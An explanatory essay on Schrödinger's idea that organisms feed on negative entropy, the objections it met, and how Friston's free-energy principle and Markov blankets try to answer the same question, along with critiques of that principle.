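# Schrödinger's "What Is Life?" and free-energy accounts of what agents must maintain

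## Schrödinger's question and his answer, negative entropy

*What Is Life?* (1944) is a short book by the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, on how physics and chemistry might account for living things. It is based on public lectures he gave at Trinity College Dublin in February 1943. Biologists remember it chiefly for its ideas about the gene, but in the sixth chapter Schrödinger asks how an organism puts off the decay that soon overtakes dead matter. His answer was that it feeds on "negative entropy", his name for the order an organism draws from its surroundings to offset the entropy it produces. Physicists and chemists objected to the phrase. In this century, the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a theory, the free-energy principle, that answers the same question in terms of probability, and some writers have since applied his answer to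 artificial agents.

Most of the book concerns heredity. Schrödinger pointed out that physical laws are largely statistical. Fog sinks through air at a steady speed because the random jitters of its many droplets average out. A gene has too few atoms for averaging to keep it stable, yet families pass on a trait for centuries. He concluded that the gene must be a solid-like molecule whose fixed arrangement of atoms gives rise to the organism's visible order, a principle he called "order from order". This led him to expect that living matter would involve "other laws of physics", still unknown, and he said that conclusion was his only motive for writing. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson (2025), in *What Is Life? Revisited*, therefore treats the thermodynamics of chapter 6 as an important digression. Heredity alone doesn't explain how an organism stays alive, since an animal with flawless genes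 still dies in a sealed box.

### Entropy and the argument of chapter 6

When a nonliving thing is left to itself, friction soon stops its motion, its temperature evens out, and substances that tend to react do so, until nothing observable happens any more. Physicists call this state thermodynamic equilibrium, or maximum entropy. A living thing goes on moving and exchanging material for much longer than one would expect of a nonliving thing, and Schrödinger considers this the characteristic feature of life.

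Entropy, he insists, is a measurable quantity like the length of a rod. To find how much a body gains, one heats it in small reversible steps, divides each portion of heat by the absolute temperature at that step, and adds up the results. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules at 273 kelvin, so the gram gains about 1.2 joules per kelvin. Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs gave the quantity a statistical meaning, which Schrödinger writes as

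entropy = k log D

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and D measures the atomic disorder of the body. In modern terms, D is the number of microscopic arrangements the body could be in, given what one can observe from outside.

His illustration uses two glasses in a closed case at constant temperature, one with pure water and one with sugar water. The pure water has the higher vapour pressure, so it slowly evaporates and condenses on the solution until the sugar has spread through all the water. The change becomes noticeable after about a day. If the volume of a dilute solution doubles, each sugar molecule has twice as many places to be, and D doubles once for every sugar molecule. For a mole of table sugar, 342 grams, the entropy rises by about 5.8 joules per kelvin.

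Schrödinger asks what an organism gains by eating, drinking and breathing. He finds it absurd to answer that it gains by exchanging material, as the German word for metabolism, *Stoffwechsel*, suggests, because any atom of nitrogen or sulphur is as good as another of its kind. He also rejects energy as the answer, since an adult's energy content stays constant and one calorie is worth as much as another. He makes fun of restaurants that print the energy value of each dish on the menu.

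Entropy is different because every process in the body produces it. If it stayed there, the organism would drift towards maximum entropy, which is death. "What an organism feeds upon is negative entropy," Schrödinger writes, and then puts it less paradoxically by saying that metabolism rids the organism of the entropy it cannot avoid producing. Entropy is proportional to log D, where D is a measure of disorder. Its reciprocal, 1/D, can serve as a measure of order, and since log (1/D) is minus log D, entropy with a minus sign also measures order. Animals take in that order with their food, and plants get most of theirs from sunlight.

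The physiologist Erich Gnaiger (1994), in *Negative Entropy for Living Systems*, sets the reasoning out as a balance. In slightly simpler notation it reads

dS/dt = P − E

where S is the organism's entropy, P the rate at which it produces entropy and E the rate at which it exports entropy on balance. By the second law of thermodynamics P is never negative. E may have either sign. An adult in a steady state, whose entropy stays constant while matter and energy flow through, must have E equal to P, and Schrödinger's "negative entropy" is this net outflow under another name.

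None of this breaks the second law. Entropy cannot fall in an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, but an organism exchanges both. It can hold its entropy steady, or even lower it while growing, as long as the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much as its own falls. A refrigerator likewise cools its contents by warming the kitchen.

The idea was not new in 1944. Nicholson traces the apparent conflict between life and the second law to Hermann Helmholtz and Lord Kelvin, and quotes the chemist Frederick Donnan, who wrote in 1928 that an animal lives because its food and oxygen are not in equilibrium. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) notes that Boltzmann had already described the struggle for existence as a struggle for entropy. Schrödinger himself acknowledged his debt to Boltzmann.

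### A resting adult

A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat through skin at about 306 kelvin (33 °C). Dividing the heat by the temperature gives an entropy export of roughly 0.33 joules per kelvin each second, or about 28 kilojoules per kelvin a day, which is as much entropy as 23 kilograms of ice gains in melting. A room at 293 kelvin gains slightly more, about 0.34 joules per kelvin each second, because heat passing from warm skin to cooler air produces more entropy.

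The estimate assumes that the skin has one temperature, that the body is in a steady state, and that only heat carries entropy, which leaves out food, breath and waste. Measurements suggest that these simplifications introduce little error at rest. In *Continuous Monitoring of Entropy Production and Entropy Flow in Humans*, Brodeur, Notley and colleagues (2023) put eleven middle-aged men in a chamber that records heat loss and found a resting entropy production of 0.18 watts per kelvin per square metre of skin. Over their average skin area of 2.0 square metres, this comes to 0.36 joules per kelvin each second. The chamber was at 35 °C, which may have raised the figure. They compare their result per square metre with Aoki's earlier value of 0.172, derived for a single man in cooler air, and cite Aoki's finding that the flow of respiratory gases contributes a negligible amount.

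The steady state is the weaker assumption. When the men began to cycle, entropy production rose immediately but export rose slowly, so entropy built up in the body. Some of it remained after an hour's rest at the end. Production and export roughly balance over a whole day, but often not from minute to minute.

### Free energy, charcoal and the menu cards

Physicists told Schrödinger that he should have written about free energy. Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. At constant pressure it equals the heat content minus temperature times entropy, so it can fall either because the system loses heat or because its entropy rises. The free energy in Friston's principle is a statistical quantity with a similar formula. In a note added to the 1948 edition, Schrödinger agreed that free energy was the more familiar notion and said he would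 have used it if he had been writing for physicists. He feared that lay readers would treat the word "free" as decoration and think only of energy.

For the resting adult, the choice of word makes no difference, as Gnaiger shows. Irreversible processes destroy free energy at a rate equal to temperature times entropy production. In a steady state, the organism must replace the lost free energy with food and export the entropy it produces. If it does no outside work, its intake of free energy therefore equals temperature times its export of entropy. In the example above, 0.33 joules per kelvin each second times 306 kelvin gives the original 100 watts.

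The low-temperature physicist Francis Simon, once a colleague of Schrödinger's at Oxford, had a better objection. If food matters for its order, he asked, why do people need complicated organic compounds rather than charcoal or diamond pulp? Schrödinger conceded the point. Coal together with the oxygen to burn it is also highly ordered in the physicist's sense, as the heat from burning it shows. So order doesn't determine whether something is edible.

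Max Perutz later reported that Simon also thought the entropy difference between the reactants and products of the body's reactions was too small to matter much. Standard tables support this for glucose. Oxidising one mole raises the entropy of the substances involved by about 260 joules per kelvin. The reaction also releases about 2,800 kilojoules of heat, which at skin temperature carries away about 9,200 joules per kelvin of entropy. Nearly all the entropy therefore leaves the body as heat, and hardly any of this export depends on food being more orderly than waste.

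Schrödinger therefore made a second concession. He wrote that the energy in food does matter and that he had been wrong to mock the menu cards, because the body must give off heat to dispose of surplus entropy, and must then replace that heat. His original argument had a plain flaw. He had dismissed energy because an adult's energy content stays constant, but on his own account an adult's entropy stays constant too. The difference is that the body produces entropy but cannot produce energy. His point about the entropy balance therefore stands, but the body needs energy to maintain that balance.

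Two Nobel laureates in chemistry returned to the subject in 1987, for the centenary of Schrödinger's birth. One of them, Linus Pauling, in words that Nicholson quotes, called the treatment of thermodynamics "vague and superficial" and said that with negative entropy Schrödinger had "made a negative contribution" to biology. Pauling complained that Schrödinger never properly defined the system he was discussing, and that entropy alone is a poor guide to it. If a cold-blooded animal is sealed in a capsule that lets heat through but no matter, it lives on for a while, and its free energy must fall, but its entropy may rise or fall. This is right, and it shows how much Gnaiger's equivalence depends on the steady state.

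Pauling's other, deeper argument was that an account of life must explain specificity, or how a cell puts amino acids into the one sequence that makes a given protein. He thought the gene inside the cell supplies that order, and that no stream of negative entropy from outside could. Gnaiger answers that cells use free energy to get the sequence right, and export entropy in doing so. Both can be true, because accurate copying requires the cell to export entropy, but that export doesn't determine which sequence is copied.

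Perutz was harsher about the book as a whole. In *'What is Life?' Fiction, Not Science* (1987), he accused Schrödinger of jumping to the conclusion that existing physics could not account for life. In the centenary volume he wrote that "what was true in his book was not original" and that most of the rest was already known to be false. He also pressed Simon's case against chapter 6, adding that the free energy that cells draw from ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, is mostly heat content. Gnaiger replies that entropy accounts for up to 40 per cent of it under the conditions inside real cells. Perutz had a fair point that the thermodynamics was not original, though Schrödinger had never claimed to have invented it.

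### Order without low entropy

In a more recent criticism, Jeffery, Pollack and Rovelli (2019) argue in *On the statistical mechanics of life* that equating order with low entropy is a mistake. When a shaken mixture of oil and water is left to stand, the oil separates, which is more orderly, but the entropy goes up. Balls bouncing in a box eventually come to rest on the floor, again with higher entropy, because their energy of motion has become heat.

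They define order as correlation. Two variables with N_a and N_b possible values show order if fewer than N_a × N_b combinations can occur. Each end of a bar magnet can be north or south, but the ends are always opposite, so only two of the four combinations can occur, and knowing one end tells you the other. Order of this kind can grow while entropy grows. When a ball with 10 joules of energy comes to rest at room temperature, they estimate that the number of arrangements available to the ball as a whole is divided by about 10³², while the heat multiplies the number available to its molecules by e raised to the power of about 2 × 10²¹. The increase far outweighs the decrease, so total entropy rises.

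They use this to reverse the usual relation between structure and metabolism. Wood in a room full of air could burn and gain entropy, but it lasts for years because it has no easy route to the burnt state. An enzyme, itself a highly ordered molecule, opens such a route for a particular reaction. In their view, living structure persists because it opens routes by which entropy can increase. This also suggests an answer to Simon's puzzle: people cannot live on charcoal because they have no enzymes that open the route.

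Schrödinger's D measures disorder among atoms, and his entropy balance needs nothing more. Jeffery and colleagues undermine only the step from there to the visible organisation of an animal, which his talk of "orderliness" invites. They acknowledge in a footnote that the misconception they attack is not the book's main idea. They are less persuasive when they say that a local fight against entropy would make life hopelessly improbable, because Schrödinger's organism keeps its entropy low by raising the entropy of its surroundings, which is not improbable. Nor have they calculated that life is likely; they say only that the usual reasons for thinking it unlikely fail.

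### Flames and storms

Many nonliving things also meet the condition Schrödinger stated for living things. Hurricanes and dust devils would die away without a supply of free energy, and *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) attributes their persistence to the same export of entropy that sustains organisms. The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such things dissipative structures, a class that includes candle flames, whirlpools and cells.

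The rate of entropy export does not distinguish living things from nonliving ones either. Per kilogram, a human produces entropy about 200,000 times as fast as the Sun, according to *Global statistical entropy and its implications for the main sequences of stars* (2026). But a household candle, which gives off some tens of watts from a few dozen grams of wax, produces entropy much faster per kilogram than a human does.

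*Heatomics* (2026) offers a finer test. Total entropy production in a steady state must be positive, but some of the many internal motions that add up to it might contribute negative amounts. The paper hypothesizes that these small negative terms are the signature of living matter. This remains a hypothesis, since both contributions in the experiment it describes were positive.

Schrödinger seems to have seen how little negative entropy captures. In a 1953 letter to the physicist Léon Brillouin, which Nicholson quotes, he remarked that the negative entropy in the organisation of a steam engine, a cat or an oak tree is thermodynamically insignificant beside what that organisation means to us. A cat that died a minute ago has very nearly the entropy it had when alive. The formula k log D depends on how many arrangements are open to a body, not on which of them a cat must stay within to stay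 alive.

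## The free-energy answer: staying within characteristic states

A living cat will still be at about 38 °C tomorrow, while one that has just died will be at room temperature. The living cat's body keeps returning to a few of the many states it could be in, those in which it is warm, breathing and neither starved nor dehydrated. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*, define a kind of organism by such characteristic states and try to explain how an organism stays within them. They rely on the free-energy principle, the claim that anything that persists as a distinct thing will look as if it minimises a statistical quantity called variational free energy.

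### From heat to probability

Suppose a biologist sorts the possible conditions of an animal into 100 states. If the animal were equally likely to be in any of them, the entropy of its distribution over states would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. If it spends 95 per cent of its time spread evenly over five states and the rest spread over the other 95, the entropy is only about 2.0 nats. In general,

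H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each state. For D equally probable states this comes to ln D, which is Schrödinger's formula without Boltzmann's constant. H is therefore a pure number, and the states need not be arrangements of atoms. They can be ranges of body temperature, levels of blood sugar or places.

Surprise, in this technical sense, is the negative logarithm of the probability of a single sensory state under a model. A sensory state with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6 nats. The long-run average of surprise is entropy, and *Generalised free energy and active inference* uses this to derive a rule of behaviour from the persistence of living things. It argues that living things occupy few of their possible states, so their entropy is low, and that they must therefore minimise their surprise "at any given time". The last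 step goes too far, because surprise can occasionally be high while its average stays low.

An organism cannot easily work out its surprise, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of everything that might have caused a sensation. Variational free energy is a substitute that it could work out. It requires a generative model, which is a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce sensory states. It also requires a belief, which here means any probability distribution over those causes. Bayes' rule gives the best belief after a sensation, the exact posterior. Then

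F = surprise + divergence of the belief from the exact posterior

The divergence is the average, under the belief q, of ln (q/p), where p is the posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero when q and p match, so F is never smaller than surprise. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2025) also writes F as the belief's divergence from the prior plus the average surprise of the sensation given each possible cause. One can calculate this form from the model and the belief alone, without knowing the total surprise.

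### A fish in cold water

Suppose a fish's model gives warm water a probability of 0.8 and cold water 0.2. The fish's temperature sensor reads "cold" with probability 0.1 in warm water and 0.9 in cold water.

The sensor reads "cold". Under the model, this reading has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so its surprise is 1.35 nats. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of cold water is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. If the fish keeps its prior belief, F is 1.86 nats, because that belief diverges from the posterior by 0.52 nats. Once the fish updates its belief to match the posterior, F falls to 1.35 nats.

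Perception cannot lower F any further, because the reading itself is still improbable. But the fish can also swim until the sensor reads "warm", which has probability 0.74. Surprise then falls to 0.30 nats, and so does F, provided that the fish updates its belief again. If it still believed that the water was probably cold, F would be 2.19, higher than at the start. Active inference describes perception and action together, as two ways of reducing variational free energy.

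The model's 0.8 represents both what the water is expected to be like and what the fish needs it to be like. A fish in a cold lake might meet cold water nine days out of ten and still have to look for warmth, so a model that only tracked local conditions would guide it wrongly. *Generalised free energy and active inference* accepts that a theorist must write an organism's needs into the model as prior beliefs. The temperatures that suit a trout have to come from biology, because the principle doesn't determine them.

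### Blankets and steady states

Describing an organism's states requires a boundary between the organism and its surroundings. Free-energy theorists define this boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of states that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. Someone who knew the blanket's states completely would learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. The blanket consists of sensory and active states. Sensory states respond to the outside and influence the inside, but the inside does not directly influence them. Active states respond to the inside and influence the outside, but the outside does not directly influence them. In the fish, the sensor is sensory and the muscles are active. For a single cell, Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, suggests that the surface membrane is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active.

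The account also assumes a steady state, in which the probabilities of the system's states stay constant, although the states themselves can change and energy and matter may flow through the system. A heart fills and empties, for example, but the share of time it spends at each stage stays much the same. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) split the motion of such a system into two parts. One moves the system towards more probable states, against the scattering effect of noise. The other moves it around among equally probable states, as in a repeating cycle, and this part keeps the system out of equilibrium.

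### The 2013 argument

Free-energy theorists used to argue that a system that failed to minimise free energy would disperse, so living things must minimise it. Friston found this somewhat tautological and reversed the argument. His 2013 lemma is that any ergodic system with a Markov blanket "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity".

1. Friston writes the rate of change of each state as a regular flow plus random noise, and sorts the states into external, sensory, active and internal. Because of the blanket, the flow of internal and active states does not depend on external states.
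2. He assumes that the system is ergodic, which means that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. That share can then serve as the state's probability.
3. Noise alone would scatter the system over more and more states. For the probabilities to stay fixed, the flow must on average carry the system back towards probable states. It may circulate on the way, and Friston compares it to walking up a winding mountain path.
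4. These probabilities cover the external states too, which internal and active states cannot respond to directly. Friston therefore averages over the external states. He concludes that internal and active states move towards more probable combinations of internal and blanket states, and so towards lower surprise.
5. He lets each internal state stand for a belief about the external states. If that belief equals the exact posterior, F equals surprise, and a movement that lowers one lowers the other.

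Since average surprise is entropy, the system's actions will then appear to limit how far its states disperse.

The word "appear" matters most at the fifth step, where a theorist assigns the beliefs to the internal states. Nothing in the argument requires the system to calculate anything. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, also write only that such a system "can be construed as" minimising free energy. Friston goes further and calls the resulting self-regulation "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests". So the lemma can be used to describe things that last, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that makes them last, because it assumes at the second step that they do.

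Friston called his proof heuristic, and Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found three formal errors in it in *A technical critique of the free energy principle*. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), the mathematician Lancelot Da Costa, whose doctorate Friston co-supervised, recalls realising as a student that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. He set out to supply them.

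### A simulated soup

To illustrate the lemma, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, which one can think of as large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" quantities that varied chaotically. Subsystems influenced the chemistry of others within a certain distance. They repelled each other strongly at close range, but those with matching chemistry also attracted each other. A weak force drew them all towards the centre. Friston prevented a randomly chosen third of them from influencing the chemistry of others.

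Friston ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds. An algorithm then examined which subsystems had come close enough to interact during the last 256 seconds, and picked the eight that belonged most strongly to the most interconnected cluster. He called these eight internal. The pattern of contacts determined their blanket, and 82 subsystems remained outside. The internal subsystems sat close together with the blanket around them, an arrangement he compared to a cell.

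Next, Friston tested whether the inside carried information about the outside. He summarised the chemistry of the internal subsystems over the last 512 seconds and used it to predict the movement of each external one. He then repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which breaks any real connection. Five of the 82 external subsystems were more predictable than the most predictable reversed one. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the binomial probability of six or more such results. The probability of five or more is 0.0034, and both figures treat the 82 subsystems as independent, although they interact. There is probably a real connection, but the evidence for it is weaker than Friston reported.

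Finally, Friston disabled parts of the structure by preventing them from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, while leaving the physical forces in place. Over the next 512 seconds, the intact structure kept its shape. When he disabled the active subsystems, they soon ended up outside and sensory ones moved into the interior. Disabled sensory subsystems drifted away, and disabled internal ones quickly passed out through the blanket.

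Friston reads this as a simple kind of self-maintenance, though none of these tests measures free energy. A simpler explanation is that he designed the attraction to depend on matching chemistry, so subsystems that no longer influence each other's chemistry tend to fall out of step, and then nothing holds them together. The prediction result also has a simple explanation in synchronisation. Friston himself compares it to the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw synchronise through the beam they hung from, and he leaves open whether the inside predicts outside events or causes them.

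The soup also has no food, no growth and no reproduction. Friston chose the number of internal subsystems, and some settings of the model gave no steady state. He says the simulations are far from explaining complex cells, and that his argument doesn't address the conditions under which blankets arise. Nearly a decade later, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues wrote in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022) that there had still been almost no direct demonstration of the principle in concrete systems.

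### The 2018 answer

Ramstead and colleagues build on this groundwork to answer "what is life?" They argue that an organism persists by moving back towards its characteristic states whenever chance events push it away. An animal's anatomy, physiology, habits, culture and built surroundings all belong to what they call its extended phenotype, so a beaver's dam is as characteristic of it as its teeth.

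They then extend the account to many scales by nesting blankets inside one another. Each cell has a blanket at its surface, and cells affect each other only through these surfaces. A group of cells can also have its own blanket, such as the lining around an organ. The same construction gives blankets for the whole body and, over evolutionary time, for the species. Larger blankets change more slowly, and what counts as purposeful activity at one scale is fast random noise at the next larger one. The levels also depend on each other, since an organ needs living cells and those cells need the organ to work.

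Ramstead and colleagues also claim that an organism's whole body is a model of its surroundings, in addition to any model inside it. They mean that natural selection and development have built regularities of the environment into the body. A fish's streamlined shape, for example, reflects how water resists motion, whether or not anything in its brain represents water. This is a much broader sense of "model". The imagined fish with its temperature sensor had explicit probabilities and could update them within a second, but a body shape changes over many generations. Ramstead and colleagues therefore propose a different process for evolution, in which selection among organisms resembles a statistician's choice among competing models.

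Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the free-energy principle is very general and places only "relatively modest constraints" on what counts as living. It cannot explain why bats echolocate and owls don't. To explain such differences, they turn to four questions that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen posed about any trait in 1963: what it is for, how it evolved, how it develops in the individual, and what mechanism produces it. They call the combination variational neuroethology. Their main example is the human brain, which they describe as a hierarchy in which higher levels predict the activity of lower ones and the errors travel back up. A researcher studying depression, for example, would ask Tinbergen's questions about it, interpret it in terms of free energy, and look for the brain activity involved. Most of the detail in such an explanation would come from psychology and evolutionary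 biology, while the free-energy principle would provide a common vocabulary for the parts.

The paper addresses Schrödinger's question about decay much more than his question about heredity. It treats genes mainly as a source of prior expectations that selection has shaped, and it has no counterpart to his argument about what keeps a gene stable. Friston had acknowledged this gap in 2013, when he contrasted his focus on boundaries with accounts of how organisms pass on genetic material. He suggested simulating a soup in which structures dissolve and re-form in cycles, to see whether the inside of one structure could encode the next.

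### Two kinds of free energy

Schrödinger's critics wanted him to write about thermodynamic free energy, which is different from the "free-energy" in the 2018 paper's title. Thermodynamic free energy is an amount of energy, measured in joules. The paper's quantity, variational free energy, is measured in nats and reflects how badly a model and a belief account for a sensation. The two share a name because they have the same formula, an average energy minus an entropy term, but in the variational case "energy" means the negative logarithm of a probability, and the entropy is that of a belief.

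Kenny complains that Friston's early writings often conflate the two, which has confused many readers. He also describes a case where the analogy is exact. If a physical system's microscopic states follow the probabilities of thermal equilibrium, and an outside influence then holds some of them fixed, the extra thermodynamic free energy is the same divergence that defines F, apart from a factor of temperature. Kenny calls the application to brains speculative. The factor is also very small, so at body temperature the 0.52 nats that the fish saved by updating its belief would correspond to about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly a fortieth of what a cell gets from one molecule of ATP.

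The 2018 paper makes a stronger claim, that surprise corresponds to thermodynamic potential energy, so that minimising average variational free energy "entails the minimisation of thermodynamic entropy". This works at thermal equilibrium, where improbable microscopic states have high energy and average surprise multiplied by Boltzmann's constant is the thermodynamic entropy. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives a similar proportionality at steady state, while noting that thermodynamic free energy belongs to a whole ensemble of particles and variational free energy to a single one. But an organism is not at equilibrium, and the states it must maintain are defined by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, not by arrangements of atoms.

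The claim fails for states of that sort. If a 70-kilogram person cools from 37 °C to 27 °C, the body loses about 8,000 joules per kelvin of entropy, but surprise rises because 27 °C is far outside the human range and may be fatal. Averaging over time doesn't help. The entropy of a body with a varying temperature is the average of its entropies at those temperatures, plus Boltzmann's constant times the entropy of the distribution over temperatures. Keeping to characteristic states reduces only the second term. For the animal with 100 states, the reduction from 4.6 to 2.0 nats is about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, whereas a resting adult exports 0.33 joules per kelvin of entropy every second.

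Surprise also does not determine how much entropy an organism produces. Da Costa explains that entropy production measures how different a process would look if it ran backwards, and that it sets the minimum energy the process consumes. Circulation among equally probable states adds to entropy production without changing any state's probability. Two systems can therefore have the same average surprise and very different energy needs. *Sentient Self-Organization* (2017) had already noted that a direct connection between entropy production and statistical entropy was missing for living things.

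A more modest connection may hold. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* argues that minimising variational free energy reduces the metabolic energy a brain uses for coding, because beliefs that stay close to the prior take less energy to represent. This concerns the energy used for representation, not the entropy of the whole body. By contrast, *It is useful to analyze correlation graphs* (2022) argues that organisms with low variational free energy tend to have large stores of thermodynamic free energy, because keeping surprise low goes along with building and maintaining a body. *Improving the Minimum Free Energy Principle to the Maximum Information Efficiency Principle* agrees, and objects that "minimising free energy" is therefore a misleading name for what organisms do. This inverse tendency is plausible but has exceptions. For example, a fasting animal can keep its temperature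 and blood sugar near normal for days while it burns its fat.

Friston's later position is more careful. In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues say that variational free energy is not the kind found in statistical mechanics. They add that minimising it increases the entropy of beliefs about the outside and "usually" reduces the entropy of internal states. "Usually" is much weaker than "entails", and the entropy here is the spread of a probability distribution, not thermodynamic entropy, which is measured in joules per kelvin. An organism that keeps to its characteristic states must still eat and get rid of the entropy it produces.

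## Whether the account separates agents from other things that persist

A trout keeps to its characteristic states, but so does the stone beside it on the riverbed. If the free-energy account is to explain what makes the trout alive, or an agent, it needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. Anything that persists has a steady state.
2. It also has a Markov blanket.
3. Anything with a steady state and a Markov blanket looks as if it infers its surroundings.
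4. Anything that looks as if it infers its surroundings is alive, or at least an agent.

Critics dispute every step. Some argue that organisms don't fit the description, others that stones fit it too well.

### Steady states

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer objected in *Laying down a forking path* (2022) that organisms change in open-ended ways that depend on their history. A caterpillar, for example, never returns to its old states once it has become a moth. Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese replied that year that a system can keep revisiting states without settling into them. This is true of heartbeats and sleep, but it doesn't account for the caterpillar. The philosopher Kathryn Nave goes further than Di Paolo and his colleagues in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), arguing that an organism's range of possible behaviours changes in ways nobody can state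 in advance, so no fixed set of equations could cover its life.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) does without the steady state by assigning probabilities to whole paths, the courses a system might take over time. It assumes only that the rules of the system's motion stay the same over "some relevant time interval". A caterpillar feeding for an hour meets that condition, but so does nearly everything else over a short enough interval.

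A steady state doesn't exclude nonliving things either. Ramstead and colleagues wrote in 2018 that living things keep revisiting the same states, while all other self-organising systems, "from snowflakes to solar systems", follow an irreversible path to disorder. But the planets have orbited the Sun for billions of years, and a mouse, which rarely lives three years, follows an equally irreversible path to disorder.

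### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as an aid to reasoning about networks of variables. Suppose that in a model, rain wets the road and a wet road makes cars skid. Once you know how wet the road is, learning that it rained doesn't help you predict the skidding any better. The road's wetness separates the rain from the skidding, but it isn't the edge of any object.

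Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that free-energy theorists had come to treat the Markov blanket, a modelling tool, as a physical boundary. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a model and change if the modeller picks different variables, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries such as cell membranes. Statistics alone cannot show that a Pearl blanket is also a Friston blanket. In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), a response to 35 commentaries, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues criticised the "indiscriminate use" of both Markov blankets and the free-energy principle.

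In *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), Ramstead, Friston and their co-authors answer a related complaint, that the theory confuses map and territory, by saying that it is a scientist's map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. This defends describing an organism as a model of its surroundings, but it doesn't settle where the organism ends. Beck and Ramstead concede much more in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). They write that a blanket shows only that one could divide a system into two interacting parts, and that every microscopic element has a blanket at every instant. To pick out the blankets that belong to recognisable things, they add a principle from outside the theory, preferring whichever division gives the simplest description of the whole. They also say that the resulting objects need have no metaphysical significance,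 which is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues wanted them to admit.

### The candle flame

In 2013 Friston denied that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. But a cell membrane also loses its material, though more slowly. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, the whole membrane turns over in roughly 4 to 10 minutes. If turnover rules out a Markov blanket, then the cell, the theory's favourite example, may not have one either.

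Beck and Ramstead blame the assumption that a blanket must stay in one place or consist of the same matter. They simulated flames travelling along a fuse, with varying supplies of fuel and oxygen. An algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxygen levels for 200 points along the fuse at 800 moments, and labelled each point at each moment as object, boundary or environment. In the best-fitting solutions, the object was the burning zone, and the boundary was its front and back edges, which moved with it. When one flame went out, its object and boundary disappeared too.

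Other solutions were odder. Some runs treated the burnt part of the fuse as the object. In Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls, a ball swinging into one end knocks a ball away at the other. The algorithm most often treated whichever balls were moving as one object, which therefore jumped from end to end.

Flames can therefore have blankets. This answers the objection that living things replace their matter, but it also removes the distinction Friston had drawn between a cell and a flame. The algorithm also assumes that a blanket exists and searches for the best one, without testing whether the boundary makes inside and outside independent.

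Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested this on simulated chemical spots that feed, grow, divide, crowd one another and die. In about 96,000 observations, the concentration of a chemical in a spot's core and its concentration in a ring just outside shared, on average, 0.075 nats of information. If the net flow of chemicals across the edge were a blanket, knowing that flow would reduce the figure to zero. Instead, the figure rose to 0.130 nats, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so knowing the flow and one side gives information about the other. Knowing the concentrations at the edge itself lowered the figure only to 0.061 nats.

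A free-energy theorist can fairly answer that net flow was the wrong candidate, because it responds to both sides at once, which Friston's definition forbids. Pearson did find that a surrounding band about as wide as the spot's radius separated the spot from everything beyond it. But, as Pearson points out, such a band would do the same in any field where influences are short-range, so one could also draw it around an empty patch of the same chemicals.

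### Which systems look as if they infer

Friston's 2013 lemma was meant to show that a system with a Markov blanket will appear to perform inference. Aguilera and colleagues checked the lemma's conditions in the simplest systems that could meet them, in which noisy variables drift back towards their averages and have weak, linear effects on one another.

Even when inside and outside affect each other only through sensory and active states, there is usually no exact blanket between them. Suppose a boundary variable pushes on one variable inside and one outside. All three drift back at the same rate and receive equal noise, and each push is as strong as the drift. Given the boundary's present value, inside and outside still have a correlation of 0.2, because the boundary's past values affected both. If the pushes are a tenth as strong, the correlation is only 0.0025. Weak influences therefore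 give approximate blankets, but Aguilera and colleagues found exact ones only for special combinations of influences.

The derivation also requires that no circulating flow connect the groups of states. In these systems, that is true only when the groups influence each other symmetrically, so a sensor would have to affect the world as strongly as the world affects the sensor. Sunlight warms a lizard's skin, for example, but the skin has no effect on the Sun. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the mathematics applies to a very narrow range of systems, which is unlikely to include living things.

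They also object that the lemma concerns the average direction in which a system moves from a given boundary state, which can differ from how its average state changes over time. They compare the lemma to the claim that the organisms in a population maximise fitness on average. That may be true, but it is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, which depends on its own history.

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel accepted that these derivations were largely correct but denied that they were fatal, and conjectured that a theory of paths would avoid the problem. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted how surprise relates to variational free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum.

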